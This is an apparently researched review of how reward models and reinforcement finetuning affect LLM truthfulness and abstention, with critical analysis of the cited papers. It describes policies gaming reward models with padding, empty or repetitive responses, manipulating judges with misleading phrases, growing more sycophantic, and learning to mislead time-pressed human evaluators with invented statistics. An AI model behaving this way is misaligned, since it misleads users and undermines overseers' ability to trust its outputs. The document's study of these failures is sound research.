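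However, some of the difficulty may come from wrong labels, because the developers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort accurate from inaccurate responses. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag suspicious items in the benchmark. About half of the flagged factuality items were mislabeled, in some cases because the supposedly accurate response contained fabrications. This proportion can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the method selects items that are likely to be mislabeled.

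The best-known stylistic preference of reward models is for longer responses. Wang and colleagues describe work by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew steadily longer during training and length accounted for a large part of the measured gain in reward. Much of the added text was padding. Longer responses can contain more false statements without being less accurate per statement. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a response with 5 claims contains at least one false claim 41% of the time, and a response with 15 claims 79% of the time. A study that reports only the share of claims that are false would show no change, although readers would encounter more false claims.

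### Confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the effect of stated confidence separately from the effect of content. They took response pairs from the original RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, with a prompt that explained the scale. In some comparisons, the two responses were identical except that one had a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other had one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, even when the dataset had marked the response as worse. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better response had the low one, the reward models gave the worse response the higher reward far more often than they did without the confidence scores.

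Whether a policy learns this bias depends on whether training prompts ask for a confidence score. In the researchers' ordinary PPO runs, none did. Their paper says these runs worsened calibration, but its results for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in 9 of 12 tests (six datasets, each with and without reasoning before the answer). For Mistral 7B, it rose slightly in five of the six tests without reasoning.

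A more informative set of runs kept the same biased reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. On Llama 3 8B, calibration error was higher than with ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 tests. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it rose from 0.425 to 0.548 without reasoning, while accuracy fell from 47% to 44%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy answered about 10% correctly without reasoning and had a calibration error of 0.895, which is possible only if it stated full confidence in practically every answer.

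The researchers propose two corrections. PPO-M finetunes the reward model to score the confident copy of a preferred response above the unconfident copy, and to do the reverse for a rejected response. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training to

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score without the confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the running average is 1 and a response scores 0.4, a stated confidence of 0.9 lowers its reward to −0.08, and a stated confidence of 0.1 raises it to 0.88. The policy therefore earns more by expressing doubt about below-average responses.

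On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3 8B answering without reasoning had a calibration error of 0.173 after ordinary PPO and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed near 77%, so the PPO-C model gave almost as many wrong answers, but its stated confidence better matched its accuracy. Neither correction uses the true answers. PPO-C rewards confidence whenever the reward model scores a response above average, even if the response is false.

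### Agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what the user appears to believe, even when it is false. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a study by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data from Anthropic. Evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing against reward models trained on preferences sometimes made responses more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

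Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward model's bias toward agreement makes a policy more sycophantic. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a prompt that implies a false belief, let $p$ be the probability that the starting policy agrees with it. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and over all other responses. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

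$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{other}})}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all of the starting policy's responses.

Suppose agreement always earns 1 extra point and $\beta = 1$. A policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing 54% of the time. Halving $\beta$, which weakens the KL penalty, raises this to 76%. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% with $\beta = 1$. The same biased reward model therefore does much less damage when the starting policy almost always corrects the user.

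Strong optimization can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average than agreeing responses. As $\beta$ shrinks, the highest scores dominate the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$, so a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the corrections' higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues found that agreement received higher rewards on a substantial fraction of benchmark prompts, and that the gap in reward predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell. Optimization amplifies this gap, but the researchers trace its origin to the preference data, where raters who favour agreement teach the reward model to do the same.

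### Errors that raters miss

Raters may also reward a false response because they cannot find the error in time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO and then paid people to judge the outputs.

In one task, the policy, a finetuned Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The team trained it once against a reward model trained on human evaluations of such arguments, and once against a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, programming, a finetuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. The team chose this fixed rule to imitate evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple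 tests of their own.

Evaluators had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. Correctness barely changed after PPO, but evaluators approved more of the outputs and misjudged more of them. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after PPO.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
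|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, fixed rule | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

As a control, the team trained policies with rewards for true correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the likely cause is the flawed rewards rather than PPO itself.

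Policies invented evidence for their answers both before and after PPO. The evidence they invented before PPO was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but evaluators found the later evidence more convincing. In one case, the policy supported its answer to a question about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues did not count how often policies invented evidence, so their results don't establish that PPO made it more frequent.

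Three minutes is too short to read a whole passage, and evaluators with more time would presumably catch more errors. But people who supply preference data often work quickly too. If a developer collected new comparisons from similarly rushed raters, the next reward model would learn from labels that favour well-argued falsehoods.

### Does a biased score make the policy less truthful?

The formula from Shapira and colleagues holds for any yes-or-no property of a response, including whether it contains a false statement. Under the same assumptions, training makes false responses to a prompt more likely only if their average $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher than that of the alternatives, such as true answers and abstentions. A reward model can be clearly biased toward confidence or length without meeting this condition if it also penalizes enough errors to outweigh the bias.

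The direct evidence that learned rewards increase falsehood is strongest for agreement with a user's false beliefs and thin for false statements in general. The share of false facts fell with both of Kang and colleagues' reward models, and correctness stayed roughly level in Wen and colleagues' experiments. In Leng and colleagues' runs, the clearest change was in the confidence policies expressed. RewardBench 2 tests only the reward model, so it cannot show what a policy would learn from the reward model's mistakes. None of these experiments trained a policy to reason at length before answering.

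Even a reward designed to measure factuality can favour something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several such rewards, which combine scores for factual accuracy with other terms, including rule-based format checks. The reward used by the FactGRPO method rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term. The reward used by another method, FLAME, ranked the base model's responses above those of the model FLAME had trained.

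## What goes wrong when a learned reward grades long reasoning?

A reasoning model's response can run to tens of thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. Developers have mostly tried two ways of grading such text with a learned reward, and policies have learned to exploit both. One is to score every step with a process reward model, and the other is to have a judge compare the final answer with a reference.

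### Why long reasoning is harder to grade

A process reward model, which grades each step, makes more errors as solutions get longer. Suppose it recognizes a correct step 98% of the time, independently of the other steps. It then passes every step of a correct 10-step solution 82% of the time, but every step of a correct 100-step solution only 13% of the time. Such a model is also difficult to train. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.

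Long text also takes a reward model further from its training data. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ responses of 10 tokens and $10^{50{,}000}$ of 10,000 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones grows quickly too, so any dataset covers a smaller share of them. The text being scored may also be longer than any the reward model was trained on. DeepSeek limited the training sequences for its helpfulness reward model to 8,192 tokens but set no explicit limit on the length of the text the model later scored.

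A correct final answer can hide false steps, for example when two arithmetic errors cancel out. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage policies to guess and check answers instead of deriving them. The paper doesn't claim causality, and it proposes a controlled training experiment as the next test.

### How adding up step scores rewards padding

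Process reward models score each step, so they should catch more of these hidden errors. But the training algorithm has to combine the step scores, and reinforcement learning normally adds them up. The table shows four invented responses to the same problem, with step scores between −1 and 1. A filler step, which is a harmless remark such as a restatement of the question, scores 0.6.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
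|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Correct, after three filler steps | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| False last step | 0.6, 0.5, −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| False last step, after three filler steps | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, −0.8 | 2.1 | −0.8 |

With summation, three filler steps double the correct response's reward and raise the false response's reward above that of the unpadded correct response. With the minimum, adding filler doesn't change the reward.

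The choice also affects which steps training reinforces. The *return* of a step is the reward credited to it, normally the sum of the scores from that step onward. In the last row, the returns are 2.1, 1.5, 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.8. Without a baseline, training would therefore make the filler more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, instead credit the minimum score to the worst step and every step before it, and zero to any step after it. All six steps in the last row then have a return of −0.8.

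In practice they use a smooth approximation. They replace each score $r_i$ by

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and add up the results as usual. The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and as $T$ approaches zero the sum approaches the minimum. At their setting of $T = 0.1$, the correct response in the table scores 0.54 without filler and 0.57 with it, so a small incentive to pad remains.

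### Training against a process reward model

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect. A common alternative scores a step by how many continuations sampled from it reach the right answer, but this can give a high score to a false step if the policy usually recovers from it. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the reward model's average F1 score was 57.5, slightly above the best previous result.

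The team then trained policies on about 8,000 competition mathematics problems. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The model learned to write the plan that usually begins a solution and then stop without solving the problem, because planning steps scored well and attempted solutions often contained errors.

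With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint reached 49.3%. Training with a rule that checked final answers reached 48.3%, but took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The best average, 53.3%, came from combining the process reward with rule-based rewards on about a tenth of the problems. Most of that advantage comes from one test, AMC23, where the combined reward led to 82.5% and each of the others to 60.0%. Without AMC23, the three averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. But the combination also scored highest on two other base models, where its lead does not depend on AMC23. These figures all measure final answers, so they don't establish whether the reasoning contained fewer false steps.

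Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At step 270, the process reward was still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to give irrelevant pleasantries or empty responses, which the reward model scored highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that their reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Using the minimum may also contribute, since an added step can lower it but never raise it. This kind of hacking occurred in every run that used the process reward alone. Checking a tenth of the answers by rule prevented it, presumably because an empty response never matches a reference answer.

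Checking final answers with a rule doesn't prevent every failure either. In another run with the combined reward, the team doubled the weight of the process scores, and training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the policy had started to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The rule counted them as correct, so training reinforced the repetition. The team then gave zero reward to any response flagged by a repetition detector, but the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

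*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports an earlier problem with summing step rewards, in which policies trained with process reward models wrote nonsensical text and unnecessary steps. It proposes clipping the step rewards and transforming them so that their total stays bounded. Its experiments covered models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### How often do answer checkers make mistakes?

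The alternative is to check only the final answer. A rule can usually do this when the answer is a single number, but many correct answers can be written in more than one way. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested both rules and judges as *verifiers*, their term for anything that decides whether an answer matches the reference. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label which were correct. On a sample of 1,000, its labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

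Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones. One rejected "45°" because the reference answer was $\pi/4$. The simplest of three widely used verifiers, which mostly compares text, rejected 14% of a strong model's correct answers on average. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and did better, but on a dataset of general science questions all three rejected at least 42% of correct answers. The verifiers also rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, partly because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

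The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar problems with Math-Verify, the rule-based verifier the Skywork team used. Math-Verify could still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers. Parsing the reference answer could also change the mathematical expression, so even a perfect answer might not match.

A judge can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues therefore combined rules with judges, so that a judge reconsiders only the answers that a rule rejects. They used these combinations to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows each verifier's errors on DeepScaleR before training and the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks at its best checkpoint. That average was 41.0% before training.

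| Verifier | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.5% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| Rule + off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | 1.4% | 3.2% | 57.3% |
| Rule + the same judge, finetuned | 1.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Rule + general-verifier, a 1.5B judge finetuned by another team | 0.6% | 1.3% | 57.0% |

The second column is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it would rise if the policy wrote more wrong answers. It differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The third column is the false-negative rate.

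Both kinds of error affect training through the GRPO advantage. If the verifier wrongly rejects every correct response to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem. If it accepts correct responses only in a standard format, the policy learns to avoid other formats. False positives do the most damage on hard problems. When the verifier accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response's advantage is about 2.65, whether or not it is correct.

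Judges should therefore matter most when answers are hard to match by rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 judges, trained policies with both kinds of verifier, and reports this pattern. Huang and colleagues also found a larger benefit on the general science dataset. Training with the rule alone raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 36.4% to 41.4%, and adding general-verifier raised it to 45.0%.

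### When a more accurate judge makes a worse reward

The finetuned judge in the table rejected fewer correct answers than its off-the-shelf version but worked worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the judge's reward for the policy rose suddenly, while GPT-4o's reward for it fell and its benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse. The same judge failed after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and after about 200 on the science dataset. The policy trained on the science dataset scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its accuracy before training.

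The judge's test results did not reveal the exploits because the test contained only ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues then built a test from 471 problems and 13 types of meaningless or manipulative answer. After finetuning, the judge accepted 35.0% of answers with a misleading opening phrase, up from 21.7%. But it accepted only 10.6% of meaningless text, down from 20.8%, although meaningless text was one of the exploits that had appeared in training.

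This test didn't predict well which judges a policy would exploit. The off-the-shelf judge and general-verifier each accepted more than a fifth of some types of manipulative answer, yet neither was hacked during training. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf judge. Chance may also play a part, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy happens to write it. A run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe for a longer run or a stronger policy.

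The judges that best resisted manipulation were the xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The two tested versions, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in the six main categories of attack. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the larger version, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They argue that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate, since a misleading phrase can steer the judge's reasoning before the verdict. The xVerify judges also had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. But it counts against the paper's broader suggestion that finetuning makes judges easier to hack, because xVerify and general-verifier were both finetuned.

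Larger judges generally accepted fewer of the attack answers, but they still accepted some. Averaged over all types of attack, a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model accepted 1.2% of the answers, and a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on R1's reasoning tasks. It had observed that such models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them also takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek says that process reward models, which score steps, inevitably lead to reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues' runs with the process reward alone support this, but their runs combining it with rule-based checks suggest that a small number of these checks can make a process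 reward model usable.

DeepSeek found process reward models good at choosing the best of several responses. This fits the evidence from best-of-n sampling, which stays much closer to the starting policy than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek's researchers also consider a judge robust against hacking if it compares a short answer with a reference. But the hacked judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments did this, so the claim is too broad, at least for small judges.

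When DeepSeek used a learned reward for helpfulness, it applied the reward only to the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning before it. As a result, a false step in the reasoning was not penalized by that reward unless it affected the summary.

### Tasks without a reference answer

Many tasks that need long reasoning, such as writing a research plan, have no reference answer. A judge can instead grade responses with a *rubric*, a list of criteria applied one by one. For a medical question, a rubric might give 3 points for naming a warning sign and 2 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and subtract 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. The resulting reward is more specific than a single score for overall quality. However, an invented statistic loses no points if no criterion covers it, and the judge may award points for a criterion that the response only appears to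 meet.

Wang and colleagues group rubric grading with learned reward models and judges as evaluators that a policy can manipulate. The typical failures they list are concealed errors and selective compliance, where the policy does only what the evaluator checks. Rubrics can also reward each step of an agent's work, as in ARCO, a method listed in the 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

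*Generative reward models* write an assessment before giving a score. Cheng and colleagues hope such models could detect empty or repetitive responses that their own process reward model scored highly. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, generative judges were the easiest to manipulate. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned before each verdict usually led to lower peak quality than judges that did not. Neither study tested a generative model that scores individual steps.

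Some methods keep a rule-based check for any part of the task that allows one. For programming, the same survey lists Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program, so that persuasive reasoning can't make up for code that fails. DeepSeek had no such check for writing and similar tasks, so it relied on supervised training with human-annotated data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Its researchers call larger-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

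## Does reinforcement finetuning for reasoning increase hallucination?

When a rule checks final answers, the policy has no reward model to exploit, yet several studies report more hallucination after this kind of training. There is good evidence that models answer unanswerable questions more often afterward. The evidence that they state more false facts is mixed, partly because many of the comparisons are between models that differ in much more than reinforcement finetuning.

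### The same model before and after training

The most direct test is to measure a model before and after training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each model with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but that reply never earned a reward because all the problems in the standard training set had answers.

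The team then counted how often each model abstained on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP consists of math word problems that people labeled unanswerable. SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For the third set, OpenAI's o3-mini altered competition problems so that they no longer had a definite answer, and people checked the 246 problems in the test.

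In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. If the numbers start at 1, the erased number must be 7, but the altered problem omits the starting number. The numbers could then run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. After standard training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

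Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the UMWP questions fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards, a drop of 22 percentage points, or 73% in relative terms. According to the paper's abstract, training can reduce abstention by more than 80%. That figure is also relative, since the models' average abstention rates were at most about 20% before training. Across four models and three test sets, nine of the twelve abstention rates after training were 2% or lower.

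Training therefore made an existing weakness worse. The size of the effect is less certain, because only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted as abstention. A response that explained what was missing would have counted as a failure, so part of the fall in abstention could be a change in how the models express doubt. The abstention rates reported for Llama 3.1 8B after standard training are also inconsistent. They are 0% or 1% on every test set in the results table, but average 20% to 25% in the description of the training curves.

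The reward probably caused the fall in abstention. When the team kept the same training algorithm but made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded abstention on those, three of the four models abstained on most of the UMWP questions.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar effect with a broader measure of abstention. Their benchmark draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit essential information. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing its weight. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct serves as the judge and counts a response as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. On a human-labeled sample, the judge was right 88% of the time.

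The researchers applied the benchmark to Tülu 3, a series of open models with a released checkpoint from each stage of training. On most types of question, abstention improved during supervised training and DPO, then fell in the last stage, which used PPO with verifiable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this. Questions with missing context were an exception to the early improvement, with abstention dropping sharply during supervised training.

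The Tülu comparison is strong evidence because the last two checkpoints differ only by the reinforcement stage. Together with the experiments by Shi and colleagues, it makes a good case that rewarding only correct answers reduces abstention. Neither study shows whether such training also makes a model state more falsehoods in response to answerable questions.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

Li and Ng studied false facts by comparing released reasoning models with similar models not trained for extended reasoning, using three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In both, a judge decides whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model must pick the correct one of two answers to a question. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for two pairs of models, with the reasoning model second in each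 pair.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests. Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement finetuning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. But OpenAI also trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning, and o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three. Li and Ng did not include this pair in the comparison that supports their conclusion.

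In four of the six pairs in that comparison, the reasoning model is a model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. These pairs account for some of the largest differences. On TruthfulQA, the distilled Qwen 7B model gave truthful answers 6.9% of the time, against 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On HalluQA the figures were 3.1% and 32.0%. A reward cannot have directly caused these differences, though they may be evidence about the effects of distillation.

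Some of the scores are also too low for a lack of knowledge to explain. Random guessing on HaluEval-QA would be right about half the time, but the distilled 7B model scored 11.6%. Either it usually chose the false answer or, perhaps more likely, many of its responses contained no choice that the scoring could recognize. In the second case, the test partly measured whether models followed the required format.

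To find out why R1 did worse than V3, Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. They traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps and suggest that the cause is a reward that ignores those steps. The sample can't establish this because it leaves out questions that R1 answered correctly and V3 did not, which a fair comparison would need.

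### Supervised training, reinforcement learning or both

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a different conclusion about the same two DeepSeek models. They found that R1 was more accurate than V3 on both SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that its developers had selected to be hard for GPT-4, and 17,944 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory, and Qwen3-32B judged whether each answer matched the reference.

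Yao and colleagues sorted reasoning models into three groups by training method. The first group had supervised training on long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The second had only the reinforcement learning, and the third had only the supervised training. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model and its non-reasoning counterpart, in percentage points.

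| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised + reinforcement | DeepSeek-R1 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| | Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Supervised only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.1 | −5.7 |
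| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.3 | −16.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −5.0 | +1.1 |
| | Qwen3-14B | −2.6 | +1.7 |

Every model in the first group became more accurate on both tests. In the other two groups, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 results. The researchers conclude that combining supervised training with reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, while using either alone increases it.

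The losses after supervised training alone show that a reasoning model can become less accurate without any reinforcement learning, so a drop in a distilled model's accuracy is not evidence that the reward caused it. A distilled model could still inherit habits that its teacher learned from a reward, such as always answering. It could also learn to state facts it doesn't know, because its training text comes from a model that knows more.

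The gains in the first group are harder to attribute to training. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning, and its row compares those two modes of the same trained network, so the difference measures the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. For DeepSeek-R1, the natural baseline would be DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any finetuning, but it was too expensive for the team to run, so they used the finished V3, which had its own finetuning.

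None of the four comparisons in the first group includes the model just before its reinforcement stage, so the gains could come from the supervised stage or from other data that developers add when preparing a flagship model for release. The second group isolates reinforcement learning better, since those models started from the base models in the comparison. But the models come from different developers, who used different data and settings. Yao and colleagues did not train any models themselves, and they call for more controlled experiments.

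The amount that training changed the parameters doesn't explain the losses. To test whether training had overwritten factual knowledge, the team measured how far the average parameter had moved from its starting value. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters had moved almost 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost 3 points on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20. A small change could still do damage if it affected how the model retrieves facts.

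### How long reasoning leads to wrong answers

Yao and colleagues also describe two patterns in the wrong answers of one model from each group. In *flaw repetition*, the model keeps trying what look like new lines of reasoning but returns to the same faulty idea. In *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer does not follow from the reasoning before it.

In one example of flaw repetition, DeepMath-Zero was asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It invented a quotation and repeated it with slight variations until it ran out of space, so it never gave an answer. In an example of a mismatch between reasoning and answer, the distilled Qwen 32B model was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but named Fred Hager in its answer.

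Another judgment by Qwen3-32B supplied the frequencies below, as percentages of each model's wrong outputs.

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised + reinforcement | 5.6 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement only | 17.8 / 14.7 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Supervised only | 9.7 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 |

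The paper's text describes the distilled model as the 32B version, but its table lists the 7B version. The three models also differ in size, so the differences in their results may not come from the training method.

Neither pattern is common enough to explain most of the errors. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. If 14.7% of the incorrect outputs contained flaw repetition and 4.3% a mismatch, the two patterns together affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would have answered all of those questions correctly without these patterns, more than a third of its 20-point drop in accuracy would remain unexplained.

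When flaw repetition makes a response run out of space, the response has no final answer, so users see no false statement unless they read the reasoning. It still lowers test accuracy as much as a confident false answer does, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the instruction-following models they were built on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct respectively. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1 answered the answerable questions more accurately than its counterpart. In one case, s1.1 made up information missing from a word problem and used it to solve the problem.

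AbstentionBench covers 20 models, but the 24% average comes from only two pairs of models, and at least one of the two reasoning models is distilled. The figure supports the claim that reasoning models abstain less, but the Tülu checkpoints are much better evidence about the effect of a verifiable reward.

The researchers also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, before they forced it to answer. With more tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention got worse on UMWP and did not improve on a set of school math problems with the context removed. R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed the same trend. Results were mixed for o1, whose "reasoning effort" setting is the only control outsiders have.

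The longer reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the final answer was still definite, so a user who saw only that answer would not learn of the doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Results for the same model can conflict across tests. R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained less than Llama 3.3 70B, and its SimpleQA accuracy was 5 points lower, but its TriviaQA accuracy was about 1 point higher. o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on Li and Ng's tests but not generally better at abstaining on AbstentionBench. Resisting a misconception, recalling a fact and noticing that a question has no answer are different abilities, and training can improve one while damaging another.

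### When accuracy and hallucination rise together

Yao and colleagues measure hallucination by accuracy, which counts "I don't know" and a false answer as equally bad. Suppose one model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly and 75 falsely. A second model answers 20 correctly and 10 falsely, and abstains on 70. The first model is more accurate, but it makes 7.5 times as many false statements.

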